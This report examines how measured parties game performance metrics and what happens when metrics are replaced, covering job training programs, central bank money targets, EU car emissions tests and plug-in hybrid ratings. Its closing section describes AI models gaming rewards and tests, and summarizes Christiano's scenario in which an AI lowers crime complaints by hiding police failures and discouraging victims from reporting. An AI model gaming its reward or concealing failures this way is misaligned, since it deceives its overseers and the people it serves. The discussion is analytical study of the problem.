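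Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI makes workers' output more similar, so it matters less whom an employer hires. If so, losing a good signal of ability does less harm than it once would have. But more similar output does not explain why employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation in 2023 and hardly changed their response to price. They still seem to have wanted better workers and looked for another way to identify them.

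Cover letters therefore support much of the optimists' argument. When the letters became less informative, employers noticed within weeks and relied on them less, without any coordination. But the argument also depends on users having a practical substitute that is about as good. Employers on Freelancer.com already had reviews, which is more than most employers have for a first-time applicant, and even there the evidence does not show that reviews replaced the information proposals had provided.

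## How optimization moves to the replacement metric

When employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to proposals and more to reputation, workers had a stronger reason to get good reviews by any means they could. Dropping a gamed metric does not change what those being measured want, so they still have an incentive to fake whatever is rewarded next. How soon they do so depends on how easy the new metric is to fake, which the people who adopt it rarely know at the time.

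### The proxy treadmill

John and colleagues call this cycle a "proxy treadmill", a term they take from the biologists McCoy and Haig. Those being measured find an easier way to raise their score. Users respond by demanding higher scores or changing what they measure, and those being measured look for a way around the change. The signal may never stabilize, and it tends to grow in size and complexity. For example, academics publish more papers, while universities add new measures of influence to publication counts.

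A metric can be gamed, replaced and gamed again without anyone intending it. In early pregnancy, the bodies of some primates' ancestors used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a mimic of the hormone, which improved their chances of survival. Mothers came to require more of the mimic, embryos produced more, and mutations made it last longer in the blood. Embryos now produce enormous amounts, which mothers need to continue the pregnancy.

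John and colleagues do not expect every signal to be gamed and then replaced. Some are too closely tied to the goal to fake, and others inflate but stay in use, as grades have. An institution that tries to stop the inflation alone can put itself at a disadvantage. When Princeton tried to halt grade inflation, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up.

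Officials in Hanoi changed the metric for their rat bounty once, though not because of gaming. They feared bubonic plague and at first paid rat catchers for each corpse. Over the following months the catchers delivered exponentially more corpses, but the number of rats underground seemed unaffected. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials started paying for tails instead and opened the scheme to the public, at one cent a tail. Residents soon brought in thousands of tails. Rat farming followed, and the farmed rats were eventually released.

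For convenience, the officials had switched from corpses to tails, a metric that was easier to game. A tail proves only that someone had hold of a rat, whereas a corpse proves that the rat is dead. Someone who breeds a rat and kills it for the bounty wastes public money but leaves the city with no more rats than before. The officials also widened the scheme at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the farming was due to the new metric and how much to the larger number of people who could earn money from it.

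### How measures run down

Metrics can also lose their power to tell good performance from bad without anyone gaming them. In 1994 the management researchers Meyer and Gupta identified four processes by which measures lose this power. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (Van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) summarizes them.

In the first process, which Meyer and Gupta call positive learning, people get better at their work until nearly everyone does well. Suppose the quality of a group of surgeons has a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1. The measure then explains 80% of the variation in quality. If the weaker surgeons improve until the variance in quality is 1, patients get better care, but the same measure explains only 50% of the variation.

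Selection has the same effect. If a hospital replaces its worst surgeons with better ones, its surgeons become more alike, and measurement error accounts for a larger share of the differences between their scores.

Perverse learning is gaming by people who have learned what the measure covers. Finally, Meyer and Gupta use the term suppression for cases where people ignore differences in performance that still exist. Employers who gave five stars to freelancers they would never rehire did something similar.

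When a metric stops separating people, that is only weak evidence of gaming, because the same thing happens when people improve (positive learning) or when stronger performers replace weaker ones (selection). In those cases the organization is closer to its goal than before, and if it drops the measure it has nothing to restore. Meyer (2003), in *The running down of performance measures*, notes that managers may struggle to tell real improvement from gaming because the performance they want lies in the future. On this view, they have to keep checking their measures and adding new ones as the old ones deteriorate.

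Meyer and Gupta also claim that replacements correlate only weakly with the measures they replace. This makes sense, because a new measure that ranked everyone as the old one did would add no information. But a weak correlation does not show that the replacement is good. If two measures each explain a quarter of the variation in the goal and have unrelated errors, the correlation between them is only 0.25, yet together they explain 40%. If the new measure is unrelated to the goal, the correlation is zero. A manager with 30 employees could not reliably tell these two cases apart without an audit measure.

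### Why governments replace metrics so often

Van Thiel and Leeuw argue that public agencies are especially prone to these problems. Politicians often set vague or conflicting goals, which gives managers leeway when they turn the goals into numbers. The agencies cannot go bankrupt, and they know more about their own work than the government does. Many are also monopolies, so a dissatisfied government has no similar agency to compare them with and cannot easily switch to another provider. The government can still change the metric, which may be why the treadmill is easier to find there than in hiring.

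Gaming can move to whatever a measure leaves out. Britain's National Health Service decided that no patient should spend more than two years on the waiting list for an operation, and the average recorded wait fell. But the recorded wait began only after a patient's first hospital consultation, and hospitals postponed consultations. Patients waited as long as before, and more of their wait went unrecorded.

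Sometimes a government has good reason to replace a measure that nobody has gamed. The share of crimes that the Dutch police solved was falling, even though more offenders were being arrested, prosecuted and punished. Wiebrens and Essers traced this to changes in crime. For example, the police were more often arresting groups of people for a single offense, such as vandalism, so each arrest solved fewer crimes. They concluded that the fall was due to a flawed indicator rather than poor police work.

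### Gaming and reform in US job training

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded more than 620 local centers to train poor people and others who had trouble finding work, with the goal of raising their long-term earnings. The US Department of Labor could not observe what participants would have earned without training, so it scored centers mainly on the share of participants who had a job on the day the center closed their file. Centers that beat a target, adjusted for local conditions, received extra money. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) traces how the department and the centers responded to each other over two decades.

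Under an earlier program, centers could close a participant's file whenever they liked. They left some files open for two or three years after the last contact, which kept failures out of the statistics. The new program therefore required centers to close the file of anyone who had received no training for 90 days.

Centers then used the 90 days to choose when to close each file. If a participant had a job when training ended, the center closed the file immediately. Otherwise it waited until the person found work or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke (2011), in *Measuring Government Performance*, report that this raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

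Centers also chose which year to report their failures in. Suppose a center has a target of 64% and has closed 100 files by the last day of the year, 70 of them for people with jobs. It can close the files of nine more people who are out of work and still reach the target, with 70 out of 109, but it has a reason to hold any others over to the next year. A center that can't reach its target does better to close all such files at once and start the next year without them. Centers followed this pattern. When they were doing either very well or very badly, they closed the files of jobless participants sooner.

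Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, conclude that the centers' gaming harmed the program's true goal. If centers had only been shuffling dates, the department could have subtracted about 11 points from the average and lost little. But the centers that gamed the most produced the smallest gains in earnings, perhaps because staff spent time managing files that they could have spent on training. Badly run centers might both game more and train people worse, but that would not easily explain why people trained in June, when the accounting year ended, gained less than people trained in other months.

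In 1990 the department replaced the old measures with new ones that followed participants for three months after their files closed. Government auditors had found signs that the old measures encouraged centers to place people in jobs quickly instead of teaching them skills. The new measures also made the exact closing date less important, because they included weeks worked and earnings over the whole three months.

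Courty and Marschke asked managers at 13 centers how they had responded. Nine of the 11 who answered this part of the survey said that staff had begun to monitor participants until the three months were up. One center called people in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 and offered counseling and job placement to those out of work. Others paid for childcare, transportation or clothing. Staff also pressed employers to keep participants on until the third month. All the managers said that after that, staff offered no more placement or counseling and did not contact the participants again.

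Some of this help may have kept people in work permanently, so it may not all have been gaming. But staff who were thinking only of participants' long-term prospects would have had no reason to stop at week 13. Courty and Marschke suggest that the reform may simply have shifted the centers' attention to a date three months later.

In 1990 the department dropped another measure, which rewarded centers for keeping down the cost of each job they produced. Officials correctly thought it discouraged longer training. Marschke later found that centers offered more vocational classes once it was gone. But these classes raised earnings less than the other main kinds of training, so the program raised earnings less overall. This offset the benefit of the three-month measures, which seem to have encouraged more effective training, and it suggests that a measure users consider harmful may be preventing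 something worse.

A new law replaced the program in 2000. It extended the follow-up period to six months, added surveys of participants and employers, and introduced a comparison of participants' earnings before and after training, which seems closer to the goal. However, earnings tend to dip just before people enter training. If someone who usually earns $12,000 a year drops to $7,000 and then recovers, the measure shows a gain of $5,000 even if the training was useless. Centers could therefore raise their scores by enrolling people when their earnings were low. In 2002, government auditors confirmed that gaming still influenced who got access to services, according to *Performance Standards and Improving Government Performance*.

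Officials had some success against cream-skimming, the practice of choosing applicants who will score well whether or not the training helps them. *Curbing Creamskimming*, by Courty, Kim and Marschke, found that when the rewards for serving particular groups changed, caseworkers enrolled more people from the groups that had become more rewarding to serve, including weaker performers. However, caseworkers could still favor the most promising applicants within each group.

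### Whether rewards weakened the new measures

If people game a measure, its correlation with the goal should fall once the measure carries a reward. Courty and Marschke tested this with the three-month measures and found some evidence of a fall.

An official choosing a replacement can't tell from its past correlation with the goal whether people will game it, because data from before the reward show only how well the measure works when nobody has a reason to game it. Courty and Marschke conclude that the only way to find out whether people can game a measure is to try it. In *Dynamics of Performance-Measurement Systems* (2003), they model the choice of measures as a process in which organizations discover gaming over time.

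The three-month measures may have been poor from the start. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) used data from an experiment at 16 centers in the late 1980s. The experiment randomly split accepted applicants into a group that could enter the program and a group that had to wait 18 months. Comparing the two shows a group's average gain but not each person's, so one of the paper's methods was to compare 43 overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, education and work history.

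Neither the old measures nor the three-month ones predicted which participants gained most over 18 or 30 months, and some were negatively related to those gains. Most of these participants entered training before the 1990 reform, so gaming of the new measures cannot explain much of the failure. The result is hard to reconcile with the fall in correlation that Courty and Marschke found, because a correlation that was already near zero could not fall much. Whichever finding is right, the department had replaced one bad measure with another that only seemed closer to the goal.

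The same study found little evidence that cream-skimming made the program less efficient, and cream-skimming may even have helped slightly. Gaming that looks unfair does not always reduce the total benefit. But Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, conclude that the measures did little to increase the program's impact while encouraging centers to game them.

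### What happens when users add a second metric

The Department of Labor mostly replaced one measure with another, but users can also keep a gamed metric and add a second. The calculations below are this report's own extension of the one-signal model, with m = 2. With a single gameable score, reliance at the fixed point is 0.50, half the variance in quality remains unexplained, and a person whose gaming ability is 1 inflates the score by 1 point.

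Replacing this score with another that is just as easy to game leads back to the same fixed point. Users benefit only until the measured parties learn to game the new score.

Suppose users instead keep the gamed score and add a clean signal, such as a supervised test, which equals quality plus random error with a variance of 1. On its own, this signal would explain half the variance in quality, as the gamed score does. Users should weight each signal by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The gamed score has an error variance of 4β², so its precision is 1/(4β²). The clean signal has a precision of 1, and what users know about the population before seeing any scores adds another 1. Reliance on the gamed score is its share of the total:

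β = [1/(4β²)] / [2 + 1/(4β²)]

This simplifies to β + 8β³ = 1, which gives a reliance of about 0.42. A clean alternative therefore reduces reliance on the gamed score only from 0.50 to 0.42. The old score still adds information, so users have no reason to abandon it.

If the second score can also be gamed, and skill at gaming one is unrelated to skill at gaming the other, the equation becomes 2β + 4β³ = 1, so reliance on each score (β) is about 0.39. The table also includes two variations. Total gaming is calculated for a person whose gaming ability is 1 on every score.

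| Metrics in use | Reliance on each gameable score | Variance unexplained | Total gaming | Cost of gaming (one score = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gameable score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One gameable score and one clean signal | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Two gameable scores, unrelated gaming abilities | 0.39 | 0.23 | 1.54 | 1.19 |
| Two gameable scores, same gaming ability | 0.34 | 0.32 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
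| Five gameable scores, unrelated gaming abilities | 0.19 | 0.03 | 1.94 | 0.75 |

When there are two gameable scores, and the ability to game one is unrelated to the ability to game the other, people inflate each score less than they would inflate a single one, because each carries a smaller reward. But total gaming rises from 1 to 1.54, and the resources it uses rise by about a fifth, while the unexplained variance falls from 0.50 to 0.23. Gaming and the information users get from the scores can therefore increase together, so an increase in one does not prove that the other has fallen.

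Users learn more because someone who is good at faking one score is, on average, no better than others at faking the second, so the errors partly cancel out. If the same people are good at faking both, the errors don't cancel, and 0.32 of the variance remains unexplained. This supports Meyer and Gupta's advice to use several uncorrelated measures and to vary them over time. However, two measures that both track the goal must correlate to some extent, so only their errors need to be unrelated.

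With five such scores, users learn almost everything about quality, and gaming takes less effort than it does with one score. Each extra point on the same score takes more effort to fake than the last, so faking a little on every score takes little effort. The result would change if people first had to spend time learning how to game each new metric.

The model also assumes that gaming doesn't affect quality. In the job-training program, gaming apparently took staff time away from training, so training could have worsened while information about the centers improved.

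### Whether each round leaves users better informed

Optimists can accept that each new metric gets gamed and still argue that users are better informed after every round. Courty and Marschke read the history of job training this way. They think changes to the measures reflect learning from experience, and that measures "may need time to work". Each reform closed a gap. Centers that once hid failures for years could later hide them for only 90 days, and after 1990 they had to keep people in work for three months instead of one day.

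Courty and Marschke also propose closing the next gap by checking participants' employment on a random date that centers do not know in advance. If the possible dates covered a long enough period, centers would score best by helping people stay employed throughout.

Gaming may do little harm in some programs. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied job-placement providers as their contracts moved from partial to full payment by results. They found cream-skimming and other gaming but little effect on outcomes. Full payment by results seemed to increase placements among people who were easier to employ, though it did not make their jobs last longer.

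The slow pace of reform weakens the optimists' case. The department took about eight years to replace its first set of measures, and the next major change came ten years later. If centers need two years to learn how to game a measure and officials need eight to replace it, the measure is compromised for three-quarters of its life. Not every change resulted from learning, either. For example, companies that sold classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure.

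To test the optimists' claim, researchers would need an audit measure in every round, taken after the measured parties had time to adapt. For job training, they would repeatedly compare participants' earnings with those of similar people who were randomly denied training. They could then calculate how much of the variation in centers' true effects the measures in use together explained. If each reform brought lasting improvement, this share would settle at a higher level each time. If gaming erased the gains, the share would jump after each reform and then fall back to where it was.

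Even a rising share would show only that officials were better informed. To learn whether the goal was better served, researchers would also have to check whether average gains in earnings grew and how many staff hours went into managing the scores. Such data are expensive. The late-1980s experiment took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate, although it covered only 16 centers. It included only one round of measures, so it cannot show whether later reforms left officials better informed.

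## When a replacement brings back the original goal

After each reform of American job training, officials knew how centers scored on the new measures but seldom knew whether trainees' earnings had improved. The results of two other changes of metric are better documented. In the 1970s many central banks based policy on the growth of the money supply. From 1990 a number of them switched to targeting inflation itself, which statistical offices had been measuring all along, and inflation came down and mostly stayed down. In 2017 the European Union began to replace its laboratory test for car emissions. Official emissions figures became more realistic, but drivers' records of the fuel they used on the road before and after the change show that cars with combustion engines hardly became cleaner.

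### Why central banks targeted money

A central bank wants low inflation, but its interest rate decisions take a year or more to affect prices. Monetarist economists, led by Milton Friedman, offered an earlier signal. The money supply (M) multiplied by its velocity (V, the number of times a year each unit is spent) equals the price level (P) multiplied by real output (Y):

M × V = P × Y

If velocity is constant and output grows by 3% a year, money growth of 5% means inflation of about 2%. A central bank could therefore watch money growth and adjust its policy before prices rose. West Germany announced a target for money growth at the end of 1974, the United States and Canada followed in 1975, and Britain did so in 1976.

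Each country had to decide what counted as money. Canada chose M1, which consisted of cash and checking accounts. Britain chose sterling M3, which also included savings deposits at banks.

British banks had a direct reason to game the figures because, for much of 1973 to 1980, a scheme known as the corset penalized any bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing bills that companies then sold to investors. The company got its loan and the investor held something almost as safe as a deposit, but the arrangement didn't add to the bank's deposits. After Britain abolished exchange controls in 1979, banks could also book business abroad. When the corset ended in June 1980, much of this business returned, and sterling M3 jumped by about 5% in a month although people had little more to spend than before.

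Canadian banks faced no such penalty, yet M1 failed there too. The Bank of Canada lowered its target range in steps from 10–15% in 1975 to 4–8% in 1981, and M1 growth slowed broadly as planned, but inflation was 10.8% in 1975 and 12.5% in 1981. To slow M1, the bank had raised interest rates, which gave depositors a reason to move money out of accounts that paid no interest. Commercial banks offered them savings accounts with daily interest and helped companies keep their checking balances close to zero. If depositors move 5% of M1 into savings accounts they can draw on at any time, M1 falls by 5% even if spending doesn't change.

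The Bank of Canada dropped its M1 target in 1982. Its governor, Gerald Bouey, said that the bank had not abandoned M1; M1 had abandoned the bank. In Britain the error was in the opposite direction. Sterling M3 grew far faster than its target in 1980 and 1981, which suggested that policy was too loose, but the country was in a deep recession and inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to 4.6% in 1983. The government suspended the target in 1985 and dropped it in 1987.

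The US Federal Reserve made a similar replacement. After interest-bearing checking accounts had spread, it gave M1 less weight from 1982 and relied more on M2, which includes savings deposits. In the early 1990s savers moved money out of deposits and into bond and stock funds, which M2 leaves out. In 1993 the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that the Fed was downgrading M2 as well.

### Whether gaming broke the link

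Much of this would probably have happened without any targets. American regulators phased out limits on deposit interest between 1980 and 1986, British banks began to compete for mortgages, and computers made it cheaper to move money. High inflation also made it expensive to hold money that earned nothing. Canadian depositors who switched accounts wanted the interest and gained nothing from a low figure for M1. Only the corset is a clear case of gaming, because there the banks were avoiding a penalty attached to the number.

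The history is therefore better evidence about what happens after a metric fails than about why metrics fail. It also shows that a damaged metric can remain useful. West Germany's central bank kept its money targets until the euro replaced the mark, missed them about half the time, and still had one of the lowest inflation rates in Europe. When it missed a target, it explained why rather than automatically changing interest rates, which is closer to discounting the metric than to abandoning it. German finance had also changed less than British or American finance.

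### The record of inflation targets

New Zealand adopted the first formal inflation target in 1990, followed by Canada in 1991 and Britain in 1992. The new targets replaced an intermediate measure with the goal itself. Interest rate decisions still took a year or more to affect prices, so central banks based them on a forecast of inflation. Money growth became one of many inputs to that forecast, and if a bank found it misleading, the bank could give it less weight at the next meeting without announcing a new regime.

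The table shows average annual inflation, using retail prices for Britain and consumer prices for Canada. The British figures stop in 2003, when the government changed the index it targeted.

| Period | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 1980s | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Under inflation targets | 2.5% (1993–2003) | 1.8% (1992–2019) |

Inflation peaked at 11.1% in Britain and 8.1% in Canada in 2022, after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It returned to about 2% in both countries during 2024, although British inflation was close to 4% again in 2025. Inflation took much longer to bring down in the 1970s.

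The change of metric may explain only part of the fall in inflation. Ball and Sheridan (2005), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the seven, but it had also started higher, and after adjusting for this Ball and Sheridan found little benefit from the targets. The United States cut inflation from 13.5% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983 but did not adopt a formal target until 2012. Those countries were all willing to raise interest rates and accept a recession. A better metric can show a central bank that it is failing, but the bank must still be willing to take those steps to lower inflation.

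### How carmakers beat the old fuel test

The European Union set its first binding limits on the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars in 2009. Each manufacturer has to keep the average emissions of the cars it sells below a target or pay a fine. CO2 is proportional to the fuel a car burns, so the same test produces the fuel consumption figures that buyers see. The test takes place in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds.

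Regulators had designed the old test in the 1980s to measure air pollutants, not fuel use, according to GFEI's *Gap between reported and actual fuel economy higher than ever before*. Gardner Web's *Gap Grows Between European Test and Real-World Fuel Economy* lists test conditions that made cars look more efficient, including a "cold start" at 85°F, gentle acceleration and unrealistically low test weights. Air conditioning was off during the test. Technology that stops the engine when the car stands still saved more fuel in the test than on the road.

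In *From laboratory to road*, Tietge, Mock and colleagues (2017) measured the result for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization. They collected data on about 1.1 million cars from 14 sources, including fuel cards, car magazines and websites where drivers log their fuel. In 2001, new cars emitted on average 9% more on the road than in the test. In 2016, they emitted 42% more. An average driver was paying about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figure implied.

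Some of this gap has nothing to do with gaming, since no laboratory reproduces rain, hills and side winds. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the causes, found that driving behavior and traffic also have a large influence. But these factors could explain the gap's growth only if they had changed a great deal. Tietge and colleagues found that the gap widened for economical, average and fast drivers alike, while the share of drivers in each group hardly changed. It also jumped when manufacturers redesigned a model, which suggests that it grew because of changes in the cars rather than in how people drove.

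The timing also fits gaming. Official emissions fell by about 1% a year before the limits and by more than 3% a year afterward, when the gap also grew faster. The gap stopped growing in 2017, by which time it had cancelled about two-thirds of the official improvement since 2001. ICCT's *From laboratory to road* (2018) suggests that manufacturers were under little pressure at that point because the next targets were a few years away, and that publicity may have discouraged them from exploiting the test further.

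### What the new test changed

The EU phased in a more realistic test between 2017 and 2020. ICCT (2016) had predicted that the new test would roughly halve the gap, but warned that its loopholes could let the gap grow again. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, compared both tests with fuel use reported by German drivers. For cars first registered in 2018, the gap was 30% on the old test and 8% on the new one.

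That improvement came from higher official figures, not cleaner cars. A car that emits 156 grams of CO2 per kilometer on the road might score 120 grams on the old test, a gap of 30%, and 145 grams on the new one, a gap of 8%. Buyers and regulators are better informed, but the car still emits 156 grams. The EU also converted manufacturers' existing targets to the new scale, so the higher scores did not by themselves force manufacturers to build cleaner cars.

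Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance. The European Environment Agency (EEA) publishes the results, and the European Commission uses them to check whether the test still represents real driving. The table gives the gaps that Díaz and colleagues calculated. The first three percentage columns cover gasoline and diesel cars, including hybrids that cannot be plugged in.

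| First registered | Old test, drivers' reports | New test, drivers' reports | New test, fuel meters | Plug-in hybrids, fuel meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4% | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 37% | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 30% | 8% | – | – |
| 2021 | – | about 11% | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | – | 11–12% | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | – | 12% | 19% | 401% |

The meters show larger gaps than the drivers' reports, probably because the meter data include many company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel. Only comparisons within a column show a trend. The gap on the new test has widened, but much more slowly than on the old test at its worst, and drivers' reports suggest that it stopped widening in 2024.

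The size of the increase depends on the method. An earlier ICCT study by Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), also called *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, put the gap at 7.7% in 2018 and 14.1% in 2022. Díaz and colleagues convert fuel to CO2 slightly differently and exclude different outliers. The gap may also have been misleadingly low at the start, because the EU defined its later targets as percentage cuts from a baseline on the new test, which at first gave manufacturers a reason to declare high emissions. The Commission warned about this in 2018. Part of the later widening could come from the end of that incentive rather than from new gaming.

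Whether the replacement brought back the original goal depends on how much CO2 cars emit on the road. Díaz and colleagues estimate that these on-road emissions fell by 15% for new cars between 2018 and 2023, while official emissions fell by 28%. Almost all of the on-road reduction came from battery-electric cars. Excluding them, official emissions fell by 16% and on-road emissions by 1%. Between 2020 and 2023, on-road emissions from cars with engines rose by 2%.

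The limits did reduce emissions where manufacturers had no way to fake a reduction. A battery-electric car emits nothing from its tailpipe in the laboratory or on the road, so a manufacturer that sells more of them to meet its target really does cut tailpipe emissions. It is hard to say how much the new test contributed. If the old test had stayed, manufacturers might have exploited it further and sold fewer electric cars, but subsidies and falling battery prices also increased sales.

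### Plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge from the grid, now have the largest gap. Their official rating depends on the utility factor, the share of the distance they are assumed to cover on electricity. Suppose a car emits 180 grams per kilometer on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the utility factor is 85%, its rating is 27 grams. If its owner seldom charges it and covers 25% of the distance on electricity, it emits 135 grams, five times its rating.

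Real plug-in hybrids show a gap of that size. In *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, the campaign group Transport & Environment analyzed the newest fuel-meter data, which the EEA published in September 2026. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometer, against an official figure of 24. Those registered in 2023 emitted 138, against an official 28. The official figure fell by about 15% in a year, while real emissions rose by 5%.

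Manufacturers can benefit from this without cheating. A bigger battery lets a car go farther on electricity, so the rules count it as doing so, whether or not its owner plugs it in. T&E reports elsewhere that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 had 25% more electric range than those registered in 2021 but emitted 5% more on the road. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* explains that a low rating is valuable because a car that emits 145 grams counts as 24 toward its manufacturer's target.

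The EU began to correct the assumption in 2025 and planned a second correction for November 29, 2026. The day before, the Commission said it would postpone this correction until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometers, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The Commission argued that the delay would give manufacturers time to invest and encourage longer ranges. The EU's member states and the European Parliament can still object. Regulators had data from hundreds of thousands of cars showing that the rating was wrong, and the carmakers' lobby had asked them not to act on it.

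### Four conditions for restoration

The two histories suggest that a new metric is likely to restore the goal under four conditions. Faking a good score must be nearly as hard as earning one. An audit measure must exist. Users must revise the metric faster than the measured parties learn to game it. And the harm done in the meantime must be repairable.

The cost of faking explains most of the difference between the cases. Suppose a carmaker has to cut a model's official emissions by 10 grams and can either tune the car for the test at €50 a car or fit a better engine at €500. It will tune the car. If a stricter test raises the cost of tuning to €450, the engine is still more expensive. But if buyers will pay €100 extra for a car that really uses less fuel, the engine's net cost is €400, and the carmaker will fit it. A stricter test therefore only has to make faking cost more than the net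 cost of real improvement, not the full cost.

Money targets failed this condition badly because moving money between accounts costs almost nothing. Inflation targets mostly meet it. Banks and depositors cannot lower a price index by relabeling deposits, because statisticians collect the prices from shops. This protection disappears if the people being judged control the statistics. Argentina's government interfered with its statistical office from 2007, and the economist Alberto Cavallo, using prices from supermarket websites, found an inflation rate about three times the official one.

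The new fuel test made results harder to fake for ordinary cars, but not hard enough to stop the gap between rated and actual fuel use from widening. Plug-in hybrids still fail the condition, because a manufacturer earns a low rating by selling a car that can run on electricity, whether or not the owner charges it.

The prices Cavallo collected from websites were an audit measure, because nobody gained by lowering them. A goal can recover without such a measure, but users cannot tell whether it has or what to correct. Central banks had inflation figures as an audit measure from the start, so Canada could see that M1 growth was slowing while inflation was not. For cars, the best evidence until 2021 came from hobbyists who logged their fuel use on a German website.

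An audit measure can stop working once users attach a reward to it. The EU is considering using the fuel meters to adjust manufacturers' results from 2030. If it does, manufacturers will gain from low readings. They already collect much of the data, some of it wirelessly from the cars. The published data covered only 13% of the engine cars and plug-in hybrids registered in 2023, and a manufacturer that could influence which cars reported would have a reason to do so. Regulators could guard against this by sending independent inspectors to read the meters of randomly chosen cars, and by continuing to compare the results with drivers' own records. Inflation targets create a similar need for price data that the targeted index does not include.

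The central banks could adapt faster than depositors only after changing their approach. Canada kept its M1 target for seven years, then went just over eight years without a target before adopting one for inflation. Policymakers can now reweigh each indicator several times a year, so depositors have nothing fixed to adapt to.

Car regulators are much slower. They last amended the old test in the 1990s and began to replace it in 2017, while manufacturers could exploit it further with each model they redesigned. Dornoff and colleagues estimate that full fuel-meter data for one year's cars takes three years to arrive, because much of it comes from repairs and inspections. New models must now send their data wirelessly, which should shorten the delay. But late data did not hold up the correction for plug-in hybrids. A regulator that needs 27 governments to agree and faces an organized industry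 may know about a problem for years before it can act.

Some harm can still be offset after a delay. CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere, so an extra ton emitted in 2023 does roughly as much lasting damage as one emitted in 2027, and a manufacturer could compensate for it by emitting a ton less later. Dornoff and colleagues propose a rule that would require this. In their example, a manufacturer's gasoline cars have official emissions of 100 grams in 2023 and 80 grams in 2027, and the gap between real-world and official emissions grows from a baseline of 12% to 16% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

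1. Regulators estimate real emissions in 2027 by adding the average gap for 2023 and 2024, which is 18%, to the official 80 grams. This gives 94.4 grams.
2. They add the excess from 2023. The gap was four points above the baseline, or 4 grams per car. Spread over the slightly larger number of cars sold in 2027, this is 3.8 grams, for a total of 98.2.
3. They divide by 1.12 to return to the scale of the official test, which gives 87.7 grams.

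The manufacturer's cars would count as 87.7 grams instead of 80, so it would have to cut another 7.7 grams to meet its target. But the rule would correct only for growth in the gap after 2022, treating the gap in 2021 and 2022 as normal. It would not account for anything emitted under the old test or reimburse drivers for the extra fuel they had bought.

Inflation targets did not reverse past losses either. British prices rose 3.6-fold between 1970 and 1980, so £100 kept in cash bought only about £28 worth of goods in 1980. A target of 2% inflation keeps prices from rising that fast again but does not bring them back down. Unemployment in Britain more than doubled during the disinflation of the early 1980s, and some of the people who lost their jobs never worked again. Trust also returned slowly, and investors kept expecting inflation well above the British target until 1997, when the government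 gave the Bank of England control of interest rates.

### When the metric recovers and the goal does not

Lasting harm can make a replacement fail even if it meets the other three conditions, as in this invented case. A city owns thousands of apartments, which develop 1,000 faults a year. Tenants report 800 of them, and a repair firm fixes 720 properly. The city then starts paying the firm for each job it closes. Workers learn to paint over damp and mark the job as done. The most skilled ones leave, because finding the cause of a leak takes a day and pays no more than painting over the damp. Tenants learn that complaining is useless, and after six years they report only 300 faults a year.

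The city now changes the metric. Independent inspectors visit each repaired apartment six months later, and the city pays the firm only if the repair has held. The easiest way to pass the inspection is to do the repair properly. As an audit measure, the city also surveys a random sample of apartments every year, and it can change the contract within weeks if it finds a loophole.

At first the firm passes 60% of its inspections, because it has too few skilled workers. After four years of training it passes 90%, as good a rate as before the trouble began. But tenants report only 300 of the year's 1,000 faults, so the firm repairs 270 and leaves 730 unrepaired, compared with 280 originally. The inspections are accurate and nobody is gaming them, but they cover only reported faults, and most tenants have stopped reporting.

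If the number of reports then rises by 50 a year, it will take another ten years to return to 800. The city could speed this up by sending inspectors to look for faults in every apartment, but it would then be paying for information that tenants used to provide for free. Meanwhile, damp has spread through walls that timely repairs would have saved, and some apartments will have to be rebuilt.

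## Gamed rewards and tests in AI development

AI developers train a model by giving each answer or action a numerical grade, called a reward, which determines how the model changes. Before release, they use tests to estimate what the model can do and how well it behaves. Rewards and tests are both proxies for what developers want, such as useful and honest answers, and a model can score well without giving them that. A developer that discovers this can change a reward within days, while the EU needs years to amend a fuel test. People who study AI risk disagree about whether such repairs will keep up as models become more capable.

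### Christiano's scenario

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, he argues that trial and error works best on goals that are quick and easy to measure. A campaign can try many messages on voters and see which ones win votes, but it can't use this method to help voters work out which candidate would make the country better, because nobody can score the result. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals people can measure and goals they can't.

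Law enforcement is one of his examples. People want less crime, but complaints are easier to count. An AI system that tries thousands of ways to reduce complaints may begin with patrols that deter burglars. When those gains run out, it can still lower the count by hiding police failures or discouraging victims from reporting crimes.

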